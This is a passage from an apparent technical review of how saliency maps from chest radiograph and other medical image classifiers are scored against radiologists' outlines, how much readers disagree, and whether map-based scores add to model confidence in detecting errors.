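The simplest mark is a box. In VinDr-CXR, a public set of chest radiographs, several radiologists independently drew boxes around 14 kinds of finding. But a box around a thin, curved rim of air also contains a lot of healthy lung. An outline follows the edge of the disease more closely, but it takes longer to draw, and radiologists often disagree about where the edge is. Researchers can avoid having to locate the edge by asking for the single most representative point instead.

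Eye tracking records where a radiologist looks, but it needs special hardware and readers who are physically present, so most datasets cover a few readers at one institution. In *CheXthought*, Sharma, Long and colleagues (2026) tracked the cursor instead. Working in a web browser, 501 radiologists and trainees in 71 countries talked through 50,312 chest radiographs while dragging the cursor over the areas they were describing. The traces show what readers chose to point at, which is not the same as where they looked.

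Cursor traces are a poor substitute for an outline of the disease. The median IoU between two readers' traces was 0.604 on radiographs with a pneumothorax and 0.619 on radiographs with no finding. The traces probably reflect how readers usually look over a chest radiograph more than where any disease is.

Radiologists can also rate the map itself. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy*, Abbaspour Onari, Magister and colleagues (2025) tested a network that detects a group of inherited muscle diseases. They showed seven radiologists the network's maps for five MRI scans. None agreed that the maps avoided irrelevant areas. Five said they distrusted the model, and the other two leaned towards distrust. Ratings capture clinicians' reactions directly, but researchers must collect them again for every new map, whereas an outline drawn once can be compared with any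 number of maps.

### Three measures of overlap

The hit rate is the share of cases in which the hottest pixel of the map falls inside the mark. If $h_i$ is 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss, and there are $N$ cases, then

$$\text{hit rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_i.$$

IoU works as it does for two maps, except that the radiologist's mark $B$ replaces one of them. The researcher first has to choose a cut-off that turns the heatmap into a highlighted area. The third measure needs no cut-off. It is the share of the map's total weight that lies inside the mark:

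$$W = \frac{\sum_{i \in B} M_i}{\sum_{i} M_i},$$

where $M_i$ is the map's value at pixel $i$, with negative values removed or made positive.

All three measures penalise coarse maps. Suppose a nodule fills a quarter of one cell on a 7 by 7 grid. The best possible map highlights only that cell, but its IoU and its share of weight inside the mark are both only 0.25. Smoothing usually puts the peak in the middle of the cell, in which case the map scores a hit only if the nodule covers that point.

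The size of the mark also determines the score expected by chance. A random point falls inside an enlarged heart one time in five if the heart covers 20% of the film, and inside a nodule one time in 200 if the nodule covers 0.5%. A hit rate of 0.2 is no better than chance for the heart but 40 times better than chance for the nodule. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) uses a stricter control, which compares a map's overlap with the real box to its overlap with shifted boxes, distant boxes and boxes of random size. Overlap counts in the map's favour only if it is higher for the real box.

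### The CheXlocalize benchmark

CheXlocalize was the first benchmark to compare saliency maps with radiologists' outlines of many findings on chest radiographs. It uses the test set of CheXpert, a large collection from Stanford; the test set has 668 radiographs from 500 patients. It covers ten findings, including pneumothorax, an enlarged heart and support devices (chest tubes, pacemakers and other equipment in the body).

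The comparison covered seven saliency methods. Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and Integrated Gradients each ran on three network architectures (DenseNet121, ResNet152 and Inception-v4). Eigen-CAM, DeepLIFT, layer-wise relevance propagation and occlusion ran on DenseNet121 only. Each map was an average over an ensemble of networks, and this averaging gave a higher intersection over union (IoU) than the best single network for all ten findings.

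Two radiologists with 18 and 27 years of experience drew the reference outlines. Three other radiologists, with 9 to 18 years of experience, then outlined the same findings and marked the most representative point of each. The human benchmark was how closely their marks matched the reference outlines. The main comparison covered only images that had the finding, so it left out every false alarm.

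Grad-CAM on DenseNet121 did best overall, but its IoU was on average 24.0% below the human level (95% confidence interval 18.2% to 29.6%) and its hit rate was 29.4% below (23.1% to 35.5%). It was significantly worse than the radiologists on five of the ten findings by IoU and on seven by hit rate. The gap was largest for lung lesions, at 76% for IoU and 66% for hit rate. Its IoU was better than the radiologists' on two findings, atelectasis (collapse of part of the lung) and consolidation (fluid or other material filling the air spaces). Setting the cut-off a second way made no significant difference to the results.

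The networks detected support devices with an AUROC of 0.969, so they almost certainly used the devices themselves, yet the Grad-CAM map's peak fell on a device in only 35.5% of cases. Some of the misses may be near misses, because a tube is thin and the map is coarse. Even so, a map whose peak is not on a chest drain is weak evidence that the network ignored the drain.

The developers also examined which lesions the maps located badly. They measured how much of the image each lesion covered and fitted the smallest possible rectangle around it. Elongation was the ratio of the rectangle's long side to its short side, and irregularity was the share of the rectangle that the lesion left empty. After they scaled each property from 0 to 1 within each finding, they estimated that IoU was 0.57 higher for the largest lesions than for the smallest, 0.43 lower for the most elongated than for the least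 elongated, and 0.26 lower for the most irregular than for the least irregular. The gap between maps and radiologists was also wider for smaller, more elongated and more irregular lesions, so coarse maps do worst on these shapes. One example is a rim of air beside the lung, which is thin and often small.

The IoU tended to be higher when the network was more confident, with a rank correlation of 0.285 between the network's score and the IoU across all findings. The scoring procedure created some of this correlation, because the software emptied the map when the network's score was below a cut-off, and an empty map has an IoU of 0 on an image with disease. The hit rate does not depend on this rule, and it rose with confidence for only four of the ten findings. Confidence could still partly explain any link between plausible maps and correct outputs, so a study of that link should measure confidence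 too.

### Correct places and wrong outputs

False alarms are among the outputs most likely to mislead a clinician, but they are hard to score because the radiologist has marked nothing for the reported finding. Wienholt and colleagues included them in a later comparison on CheXlocalize. Their classifier, MedicalPatchNet, scores each patch of the image separately and averages the scores. On images where the disease was present and the map highlighted something, Grad-CAM++ on a standard network had an average IoU of 0.238 and the better MedicalPatchNet map had 0.168. When they added false alarms and missed findings, MedicalPatchNet had the higher average, 0.069 compared with 0.054 for Grad-CAM++.

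The order changed because a map scores 0 on a false alarm wherever the highlighted area lies. The combined figure therefore partly measures how often the software raises false alarms, but it does not measure what the map shows in those cases.

Zain, Mahamud and colleagues (2026), in *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?*, computed 1,528 Integrated Gradients maps for three networks on VinDr-CXR and compared them with boxes that at least two of three radiologists supported. When the networks were right, the share of weight inside the boxes was low, at most 15.3% for any network. That could still be well above chance for small boxes, because a map with evenly spread weight would put only 2% of it in a box covering 2% of the image.

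Some false alarms occurred on images that showed a different abnormality from the one the network reported. On these images, the maps put more weight on the real abnormality than chance would predict, with a pooled excess of 9.8%. A clinician who checked only the location would see that the map highlighted diseased tissue and might accept the wrong diagnosis, even if the network had not relied on a shortcut.

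The networks could also miss a disease that the saliency map highlighted. Zain and colleagues called these misses attentive and the others blind. In one network, a vision transformer, 51.4% of the misses were attentive, including every enlarged heart it missed. A highlight inside the radiologists' box therefore did not show that the network's output was correct.

DenseNet-121 narrowly failed a weight-randomisation test, with a correlation of 0.512 between its maps before and after the weights were randomised, so its maps deserve less trust than those of the other two networks. The study also used maps to explain only the finding that each network ranked highest, which excluded pneumothorax, consolidation and atelectasis, so it provides no evidence about chest drains and pneumothorax.

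### How much radiologists differ

Radiologists do not agree perfectly with one another, so a map cannot match all of them. They differ about whether a finding is present as well as about where it is. The usual measure of agreement about presence is kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ the rate expected by chance. It is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and has the same form as the corrected agreement score for maps.

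In *CheXthought*, readers agreed closely about pneumothorax ($\kappa$ = 0.92) and an enlarged heart ($\kappa$ = 0.89), but much less about pneumonia ($\kappa$ = 0.30). Sharma and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to vague definitions rather than to the rarity of a disease. Fractures were rare, but readers agreed about them fairly well ($\kappa$ = 0.70). Between 2 and 36 readers interpreted each image, but the average in this analysis was 2.1, so more than nine images in ten had exactly two readers.

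*Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (Fytas, Selby and colleagues, 2026) found much less agreement. Two consultant radiologists labelled 650 radiographs from Cambridge without seeing the patients' histories, and two radiologists labelled 735 public radiographs from the MIMIC-CXR collection in the same way.

| Finding | *CheXthought* | Cambridge | MIMIC-CXR |
|---|---|---|---|
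| Fluid around the lung | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Atelectasis | 0.69 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| Lung opacity (any abnormally dense area) | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.11 |

The figures are not strictly comparable, because Fytas and colleagues let readers answer "uncertain" and used a form of kappa that penalises large differences more than small ones, while Sharma and colleagues extracted findings from what readers said aloud. The senior radiologist who settled the disagreements in Cambridge thought that many arose because the readers did not have the patients' clinical histories. Even so, the figures vary enough that reader agreement measured on one dataset cannot simply be applied to another.

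Readers can also agree with each other without being accurate. In *CheXthought*, readers agreed almost perfectly about pneumothorax but identified only 55.4% of the pneumothoraces in the original radiology reports. Each report came from a single radiologist and could also be wrong. Still, a study that used only the readers' labels would have a different set of pneumothorax cases from one that used only the reports.

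The rule for combining radiologists' readings can determine which cases count as positive. On the Cambridge radiographs, labels that counted atelectasis as present if either radiologist saw it agreed with the senior radiologist's decisions with a kappa of about 0.90. When both had to see it, kappa was 0.21, because the senior radiologist had usually sided with the one who saw the finding. Consensus boxes, such as those Zain and colleagues used, may therefore leave out real but subtle disease, where a classifier's help might matter most.

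The choice of reference can change which model appears best. Fytas and colleagues ranked a group of fine-tuned vision-language models (models trained on both images and text) on atelectasis, once using labels from the images and once using labels from the reports. The correlation between the two rankings was about 0.21. For fluid around the lung, on which readers agreed more, the correlation across all the models in the study was about 0.96.

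### Setting a human ceiling

Differences between radiologists affect the scores of saliency maps. For one of the five MRI scans, 80% of the map's weight fell inside the senior radiologist's outline. The share inside the seven other radiologists' outlines ranged from 0 to 84%. On another scan, it ranged from almost 0 to 58%. A score against a single outline can therefore depend more on who drew the outline than on the map.

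A fairer benchmark compares the map with every reader and the readers with one another. If $R$ readers draw marks $B_1, \dots, B_R$ on an image and $s$ is the similarity measure, the human ceiling $H$ and the map's score $G$ are

$$H = \frac{2}{R(R-1)}\sum_{r<q} s(B_r, B_q), \qquad G = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r} s(M, B_r).$$

The researcher averages both over the images with a given finding and reports $G$ beside $H$. For the hit rate, the researcher replaces the map's peak with each reader's most representative point and uses the other readers' outlines as the marks.

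The map's score and $H$ are comparable only if both use the same kind of reference. Suppose three readers each mark four cells of a grid, two of which are common to all three. Any two readers share two cells out of six, so $H$ is 0.33. A map that highlights only the two common cells has an IoU of 0.50 with each reader. If the researcher instead scored the map against the majority mark, which consists of the same two cells, it would get a perfect 1, and comparing that with 0.33 would make it seem three times as good as a radiologist.

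The example also shows that a map can exceed the human ceiling by marking only the area that everyone agrees on. Something similar may have helped Grad-CAM on consolidation in CheXlocalize, though the benchmark did not test this.

The hit rates in the newer comparison by Wienholt and colleagues show that each finding needs its own ceiling. The human hit rates come from the original CheXlocalize benchmark, which compared readers with reference outlines rather than with one another. The last column gives the Grad-CAM hit rate divided by the human one.

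| Finding | Grad-CAM | MedicalPatchNet | Radiologists | Grad-CAM ÷ radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consolidation | 0.516 | 0.482 | 0.510 | 1.01 |
| Fluid in the lung (oedema) | 0.650 | 0.601 | 0.769 | 0.85 |
| Lung opacity | 0.424 | 0.395 | 0.559 | 0.76 |
| Atelectasis | 0.406 | 0.389 | 0.870 | 0.47 |
| Fluid around the lung | 0.308 | 0.372 | 0.718 | 0.43 |
| Widened central chest | 0.392 | 0.320 | 0.957 | 0.41 |
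| Enlarged heart | 0.376 | 0.269 | 0.972 | 0.39 |
| Support devices | 0.272 | 0.668 | 0.933 | 0.29 |
| Lung lesion | 0.216 | 0.564 | 0.850 | 0.25 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.195 | 0.794 | 1.000 | 0.20 |

Judged by its hit rates alone, Grad-CAM seems to do slightly worse on lung opacity than on consolidation, and only slightly better on atelectasis than on an enlarged heart. Compared with the ceiling, which is the radiologists' own hit rate, it does as well as they do on consolidation, where they score only about one half, but falls far short on an enlarged heart, which they nearly always locate. The pneumothorax row is based on very few cases, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide, from 0 to 0.5 for Grad-CAM and from 0.5 to 1 for MedicalPatchNet.

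All these figures also come from one collection of images, and they may differ at other hospitals.

Researchers should store each reader's marks, even if they also publish a consensus. Others can then recompute the ceiling with a different measure. Individual marks also show which images the readers disagreed on, and a wrong AI output may be most persuasive on those images.

### Why a match does not prove faithfulness

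A map can score high without reflecting the model, as with the method that highlights random bones in the thought experiment about fracture markers. The MRI study contains a real example. Abbaspour Onari and colleagues compared ten kinds of map, and the one with the highest share of its weight inside the senior radiologist's outlines reached 0.30. They then gradually blurred the scans, once starting with the most highlighted pixels and once starting with the least highlighted. If the map were faithful, blurring the most highlighted pixels first should have lowered the network's score sooner. The average difference between the two orders was 0.002 on a scale from −1 to 1. By this test, at least, the map that best matched the radiologist highlighted almost nothing that the network depended on.

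A faithful map can also score low. MedicalPatchNet's output is the average of its patch scores, so its map shows exactly how much each patch contributed. Its mean hit rate was still only 0.485, against 0.814 for radiologists, and for an enlarged heart it was 0.269, against 0.972. Wienholt and colleagues point out that a radiologist marks the whole heart, while a classifier may need only the part of its edge that shows the enlargement. In other cases the map may reveal a shortcut, as when its peak falls on a chest tube.

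The CheXlocalize paper acknowledges that its results cannot determine why a saliency map matches radiologists' marks poorly. The saliency method may correctly show that the model uses the wrong evidence, it may misrepresent a good model, or both the method and the model may be at fault. Altering the image can help to separate these possibilities. *Attention Without Grounding* adds such a test to its two overlap tests by covering 256 patches of each image in turn and checking whether the highlighted patches affect the output most. The classifiers trained on chest radiographs passed all three tests, while every vision-language model failed at least one.

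*Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026) starts with boxes that experts drew around the evidence for an answer. It edits the image inside each box and keeps only the cases in which the edit changes the model's answer. In those cases, the model must have used something in the box, so a map that misses it has left out real evidence.

This makes the expert's box a fair test of faithfulness, but it removes the ambiguous cases that link 1 concerns, as Sun and colleagues' image selection also does.

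### What the comparison can still do

The comparison would be more useful for link 1 if radiologists marked the suspected shortcut as well as the disease. With separate outlines of the drain and the air, a researcher could calculate how much of each map's weight falls on the drain, the air and their overlap, and so see where two methods differed. CheXlocalize has outlines of both support devices and pneumothorax, but its analysis of confidence included only 11 radiographs with a pneumothorax, and a proper test would need many more.

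For link 2, the overlap between a map and the radiologists' marks estimates how reasonable the map will look to a clinician. Researchers should record this overlap alongside the agreement score because the two are not independent. Suppose a mark covers six cells of a 7 by 7 grid, and the top five cells of two maps all lie inside it. The maps must share at least four cells, so their IoU is at least 0.67 even if the methods work quite differently. Plausible maps of small lesions will therefore tend to agree. If clinicians make more errors on low-agreement cases, the cause could be that those maps look odd or unhelpful, rather than the disagreement itself. Researchers who recorded only agreement could not distinguish between these explanations.

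## Testing whether agreement warns of model errors

To serve as a warning, low agreement between saliency maps should pick out wrong outputs that the classifier's own confidence misses. Researchers can test this without clinicians, using stored images and correct labels, so it makes sense to do it before recruiting readers. A poor result would not refute link 2. Misled readings usually involve a wrong output, but an agreement score that fails to predict which outputs are wrong might still mark the wrong ones that clinicians find convincing. The score would still be a weak candidate for a warning, because a hospital could do as well with the margin.

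### Measuring failure detection

Failure detection means scoring each output, without knowing the right answer, so that correct outputs score higher than wrong ones. The usual measure is the failure-detection AUROC, or AUROC$_f$, which is the chance that a random correct output scores above a random wrong one. The classifier's own AUROC measures how well it ranks patients with the disease above those without it, and a classifier can do this well even if nothing in its output shows which of its flags are false.

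A risk–coverage curve shows how the error rate changes if the software keeps only its highest-scoring outputs and refers the rest to a person. Suppose a classifier raises five flags, two of them wrong, and the software sorts them from most to least confident.

| Flags kept | Last flag added | Share of kept flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct | 0% |
| 2 | correct | 0% |
| 3 | wrong | 33% |
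| 4 | correct | 25% |
| 5 | wrong | 40% |

The area under this curve (AURC) is the average of the last column, 0.197, and lower values are better. There are six ways to pair a correct flag with a wrong one, and the correct flag ranks higher in five of them, so AUROC$_f$ is 0.83.

Even a perfect ranking, with both wrong flags at the bottom, would have an AURC of 0.13, because two of the five flags are wrong however the software sorts them. The AURC therefore depends on both the quality of the score and the accuracy of the classifier. For this reason, Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, prefer AUROC$_f$ for comparing scores from different networks, and *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) uses a version of the AURC that corrects for accuracy.

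AUROC$_f$ depends only on the order of the scores, so an overconfident classifier can still be good at ranking its own errors. Bernhardt and colleagues simulated two models that made identical predictions and ranked them in the same order of confidence. One had accurate confidence values, and the other was always at least 90% confident. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.02 for the first model and 0.45 for the second, but both had an AUROC$_f$ of 0.82.

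### What a new score has to add

A high AUROC$_f$ for agreement would not be enough to show that agreement adds a useful warning, since low agreement might just mark the cases where the classifier is already unsure. *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026) has an example from brain tumour scans. When the networks were wrong, the saliency maps tended to scatter or shift off the tumour, but the networks' outputs already showed high uncertainty in these cases, and the software was already referring such cases to a person.

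The researcher therefore fits two formulas for the chance that an output is correct, one with confidence alone and one with the new score added:

$$p_1 = \sigma(\beta_0 + \beta_1 |m|), \qquad p_2 = \sigma(\gamma_0 + \gamma_1 |m| + \gamma_2 A),$$

where $m$ is the margin, $A$ the agreement score and $\sigma$ the function that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The gain is the AUROC$_f$ of $p_2$ minus that of $p_1$. It should come from patients whose data played no part in fitting the weights $\beta$ and $\gamma$.

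A network's confidence in its answer is hard to beat as a warning of errors, but it is far from sufficient. Bernhardt and colleagues tried nine confidence scores on six medical datasets, including 26,684 chest radiographs. No advanced score consistently outperformed the simplest one, the probability the network gives to its own answer. Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023), in *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, compared confidence scores on four biomedical tasks in which the test images differed from the training images. None reliably prevented confident errors, so there is still room for a better warning.

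### Saliency maps at three sites

Chapagai and colleagues ran the most direct test so far of whether saliency maps add anything to confidence at a new hospital. They trained a convolutional network (DenseNet-121) and a vision transformer (ViT-B/16) on NIH radiographs, and tested both on 21,834 other NIH radiographs, 720 from Stanford Hospital and 3,000 from two hospitals in Hanoi. For each radiograph, a network made one decision on each of up to 12 findings, which gave 303,768 decisions per network.

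Both networks ranked patients at the new sites about as well as could be expected, but the thresholds chosen on NIH data worked badly there. The convolutional network caught 42% of cases of fluid in the lung at the NIH but under 1% at Stanford, although its AUROC for that finding was still above 0.82. Between 47% and 66% of all flags were false, depending on the network and the site, so there were many errors that a warning on individual flags could have caught.

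The maps located disease less accurately than radiologists did. On 520 findings from Stanford, the hottest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the reference outline in 57.5% of cases for the convolutional network and 38.1% for the transformer. The figure for radiologists was 88.8%.

To turn each map into one number, the researchers used enrichment, the ratio mentioned earlier in connection with similarity measures:

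$$E = \frac{\sum_{u \in R} L(u) \,/\, \sum_{u \in \Omega} L(u)}{|R| \,/\, |\Omega|}.$$

$L(u)$ is the positive attribution at pixel $u$, $\Omega$ is the whole image and $R$ is the chest, which a segmentation program outlined on each radiograph. If the chest fills half the image and holds 80% of the attribution, $E$ is 0.8/0.5, or 1.6. Dividing by area matters because hospitals frame the chest differently.

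Before the analysis, the researchers predicted that correct flags would have higher enrichment than false ones, and that adding enrichment to confidence would improve failure detection at the new sites. Their measure of confidence combined the margin with a mirror check, which measures how much the score changes when the radiograph is flipped left to right. They fitted the weights on half of the NIH test patients and applied them unchanged everywhere else. The table shows AUROC$_f$ for flagged findings. The last column gives the gain from adding enrichment to the margin and mirror check, with a 95% confidence interval.

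| Network and site | Margin alone | Enrichment alone | Margin and mirror check | Gain from enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, NIH | 0.646 | 0.484 | 0.646 | +0.002 (−0.001 to 0.005) |
| DenseNet-121, Stanford | 0.607 | 0.487 | 0.625 | −0.009 (−0.021 to 0.004) |
| DenseNet-121, Hanoi | 0.685 | 0.618 | 0.669 | −0.023 (−0.032 to −0.016) |
| ViT-B/16, NIH | 0.660 | 0.524 | 0.661 | 0.000 (−0.002 to 0.002) |
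| ViT-B/16, Stanford | 0.656 | 0.536 | 0.664 | +0.005 (0.000 to 0.010) |
| ViT-B/16, Hanoi | 0.681 | 0.522 | 0.676 | +0.002 (−0.004 to 0.007) |

When the weights come from the NIH, no interval exceeds 0.011, so the data rule out a larger gain at every site. In Hanoi, adding enrichment made the detector for the convolutional network clearly worse.

The margin helped modestly in identifying false flags. In Hanoi, 56.6% of the convolutional network's flags were false. Keeping only the half with the largest margins reduced that share to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the highest enrichment reduced it to 50.3%. On NIH images, keeping the half with the highest enrichment raised the share slightly, from 63.6% to 64.8%.

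Among flagged findings, enrichment was almost uncorrelated with the margin, so duplicating the margin does not explain why it failed to warn of errors. Enrichment depends on where the evidence lies rather than how much of it there is, and location did little to distinguish correct flags from false ones. A confident false flag comes from strong apparent evidence for the disease, and that evidence is usually in the chest, just as it is for a correct flag. Median enrichment for the convolutional network was between 1.55 and 1.67 for both correct and false flags.

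Missed findings were a partial exception. For the convolutional network, maps of missed findings were more concentrated on the chest than maps of findings that were truly absent, probably because the evidence for many missed findings fell just short of the threshold. The margin already captured most of this difference. But when the researchers refitted the weights with labels from each new site, enrichment raised AUROC$_f$ for missed findings by 0.030 for the convolutional network and 0.052 for the transformer at Stanford, and by 0.024 for the convolutional network in Hanoi. The researchers had not planned this analysis, and it showed no such benefit for flags.

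### Why the relation reversed

Enrichment hurt performance in Hanoi because its relationship to errors reversed. Among NIH flags with similar confidence, those with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong, so the fitted formula gave enrichment a small negative weight (−0.071). In Hanoi, more concentrated maps were more often right, so the NIH formula lowered its estimate for flags that were more likely to be right. Refitting with local labels made the weight positive (+0.348), but the gain was still only 0.009 (interval −0.008 to 0.024). Maps from LIME and a form of expected gradients showed the same reversal, so Grad-CAM was not the cause.

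Chapagai and colleagues think the mix of findings explains much of the reversal. Maps for an enlarged heart were concentrated on the chest, with a median enrichment of 1.94 at both the NIH and Hanoi, while maps for infiltration (a vague term for hazy areas in the lung) had medians of 1.44 and 1.33 respectively. If most heart flags are wrong at one hospital and most infiltration flags are wrong at another, high enrichment will seem to signal errors at the first and correct flags at the second, even if it is unrelated to whether a flag is correct within either finding.

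The results within single findings fit this account. When each finding was analysed separately, the median AUROC$_f$ of enrichment was 0.51 at the NIH and 0.53 in Hanoi, both close to chance. An agreement score could reverse in the same way, since agreement also depends on the size and shape of what the network detects.

The researchers give two further possible reasons. A program extracted the NIH labels from written reports, so some "false" flags there are probably real disease that the labels missed, and their maps would look like those of correct flags. In the Hanoi set, five radiologists agreed on the labels. The Hanoi set also has only posteroanterior views (with the X-ray beam passing from back to front), whereas the NIH set includes anteroposterior views as well. None of these explanations has been tested separately.

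### What enrichment leaves open

These results are evidence against one way of using saliency maps, and they extend to three sites a conclusion that Zain and colleagues drew from the Hanoi images alone. But Chapagai and colleagues tested where each map falls on the image, not whether different maps agree. They write that disagreement between methods, which was large in their data, "might behave differently". They also ran no reader study, so their results don't show how radiologists would have used the maps.

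Enrichment is an especially weak test of the hypothesis because, like other comparisons of whole regions, it cannot distinguish a chest drain from the air beside it. Even with a perfectly faithful map, it would not reveal that a model was relying on the drain. Enrichment is better suited to detecting reliance on markers in the corner of the film. The new sites also had few cases of pneumothorax, 16 at Stanford and 18 in Hanoi.

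### Malaria parasites and supporting methods

A pilot study of malaria gave a more encouraging result. Bitew and colleagues cut 2,847 small images from 250 photographs of blood smears. Six networks voted on whether each image showed one of two parasite species or no parasites, a distinction that affects treatment. For each image, the researchers computed maps with Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP, and counted how many of the three supported the output.

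| Supporting methods | Images | Correct outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 251 | 73.8% |
| 1 | 612 | 81.0% |
| 2 | 1,272 | 84.4% |
| 3 | 712 | 89.5% |

Adding this count to the networks' confidence raised AUROC$_f$ from 0.812 to 0.836, a gain of 0.024 (interval 0.008 to 0.041). The trend held when the researchers changed their cut-offs. For flags on chest radiographs, by comparison, the data rule out gains from enrichment of more than 0.011 with NIH weights and 0.024 with weights refitted at each site.

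However, the count compares each method's map with the annotated parasite rather than with the other methods' maps. A method supported an output only if the top 25% of its map overlapped the annotation with an IoU of at least 0.50. The count therefore can't be calculated until someone has marked the parasite, and a laboratory with an expert's mark for every image would have little need for a warning of model errors.

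Support can also be low when agreement is high, and the reverse. If all three maps highlight the same speck of stain, they agree perfectly and the count is 0. Conversely, suppose the marked box and each map cover a quarter of the image. A map must then cover two-thirds of the box to reach an IoU of 0.50 with it. Two maps can both do this and overlap only in one-third of the box, which gives them an IoU of 0.20 with each other, not far above the 0.14 expected by chance.

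The count also depends on the size of the parasite. Each map covers 25% of the image, so its IoU with a box can reach 0.50 only if the box covers between 12.5% and 50% of the image. An image with a very small or very large parasite therefore gets no support, whichever area the maps highlight. If such parasites are also harder to identify, the count will predict errors even if the maps add no information. Bitew and colleagues acknowledge that the overlap depends on the size of the marked region.

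Other details weaken the result. The table includes 1,708 images that the researchers had used to train the networks. They report the gain over confidence for 683 images from 60 held-out photographs. Yet for each species, the difference in accuracy between outputs with at least two supporting methods and the rest is identical in the held-out images and the full set, and so are the confidence intervals. The held-out intervals should be roughly twice as wide, because they come from about a quarter of the data. The rule for support also cannot have applied as stated to every image, because 412 images contained no parasite to overlap with, but only 251 had no supporting method.

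A better test would need little new work. The researchers already computed the overlap between each pair of maps, which requires no annotation, but the paper breaks down accuracy only by the number of supporting methods. Sorting the held-out outputs by pairwise overlap, and comparing the result with the model's confidence, would show whether agreement itself helps identify the model's errors.

### Networks that agree for different reasons

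Agreement can also mean that one attribution method produces similar maps for different networks. Poudel and Veksler (2026), in *Trusting Right Predictions for Wrong Reasons*, trained three networks to detect lung cancer on CT scans: a small convolutional network, a ResNet50 and a vision transformer. Their accuracies ranged from 93.75% to 98.61%. The correlation between any two networks' outputs was about 0.99, but the correlation between their LIME maps was only 0.22 to 0.25.

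The contrast is less striking than it looks. Accurate networks give most scans a score near 0 or 1, which pushes the correlation between their outputs towards 1. LIME maps also vary from run to run. The researchers used the same division into regions for every network, but they did not report how well two LIME runs on one network matched, so readers cannot tell how much of the disagreement is noise.

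Still, the general pattern appears in *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026), which concerns judgements of whether images are authentic. In that study, Grad-CAM maps from networks of different designs were moderately correlated on average, but much less alike than maps from networks of the same design. The correlation varied widely between images, so agreement between networks could serve as a score for individual cases, although a hospital would have to run several networks to get it.

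Poudel and Veksler report that in every misclassified scan the highlighted regions lay mostly outside the lungs, whereas correct outputs were associated with regions inside them. This seems to conflict with the chest radiograph results, where false flags had maps about as concentrated on the chest as correct ones. But the lung cancer study tested on a tenth of 1,190 scans, so its three networks together made only about a dozen errors. The researchers did not count how often correct outputs had maps outside the lungs. They also did not check whether the networks were less confident on the scans they got wrong, and the study would need that comparison to show that the maps are useful as a warning.

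### A test without labels

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tested a label-free agreement score against confidence on medical images from several hospitals. The most direct test would build on the work of Chapagai and colleagues, who have released their code and trained convolutional network. They have already computed Grad-CAM and expected gradients for 500 NIH, 311 Stanford and 500 Hanoi radiographs with at least one flag. Adding SmoothGrad would complete the starting set of methods suggested earlier, provided all three pass the checks on that network.

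The agreement score should be computed without labels, and its settings should be fixed on separate scans. Some disagreement will remain on correct outputs whatever the settings. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites a proof that no attribution method can satisfy a short list of reasonable requirements at once, so methods that make different compromises will give different maps. Agreement may even be lower on some confident, correct outputs, because gradients can vanish when the classifier's score levels off. The plan should state in advance that lower agreement is expected to mean more errors, so that the opposite relation counts as a failure of the hypothesis.

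An agreement score should be compared with a range of strong alternatives, including measures of confidence. For example, *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) compares its own scores with the margin, the spread of the predicted probabilities and, on some datasets, a small ensemble, among others. The comparison should also consider computation. SmoothGrad with 50 copies and expected gradients with 100 samples together require 150 gradient computations for one output. A hospital could use the same amount of computation to run several networks and measure how much their scores differ.

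The researchers would fit the combined formula at the training hospital, apply it unchanged at the others, and report the gain overall and for each finding. They would need enough flags to detect a small gain. In the enrichment study, the 95% interval for the gain was 0.025 wide for the convolutional network's 480 flags at Stanford and 0.016 wide for its 1,160 flags in Hanoi. A similar test of agreement could detect a gain of 0.02 with about a thousand flags per site, but detecting a gain of 0.005 would require many more.

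A score that passed would still need a cut-off before a hospital could use it. *A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation*, which used scans from 73 sites in eight countries, points out that setting a cut-off requires examples of both failures and successes from the place where the software will run. Failures are slow to collect when the model is good, and developers may have to collect them again after every update. Chapagai and colleagues suggest that labelled local cases are better used to retune the classifier's thresholds and confidence scores. An agreement score would have to bring more benefit than retuning with the same cases.

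## What earlier reader studies found

Evidence for link 2 has to come from experiments in which clinicians read images with AI advice that is sometimes wrong. Several such experiments exist, and most concern automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. This bias can lead a reader to report a disease that the software wrongly flagged, or to overlook one that it missed.

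### Wrong advice without a map

Radiologists follow wrong advice even when it comes with no explanation. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The researchers made up a suggested rating for each mammogram, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The suggestions for the first 10 mammograms were all correct, to build trust. For the other 40, 12 of the suggestions were wrong.

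| Experience of reader | Correct ratings after a right suggestion | Correct ratings after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group was wrong more often than right after a wrong suggestion. Both columns cover readings made with advice, so the gap between them reflects both the benefit of right suggestions and the harm of wrong ones. Sánchez also points out that software in clinical use is wrong far less often than 12 times in 40, and that no patient's care depended on these ratings.

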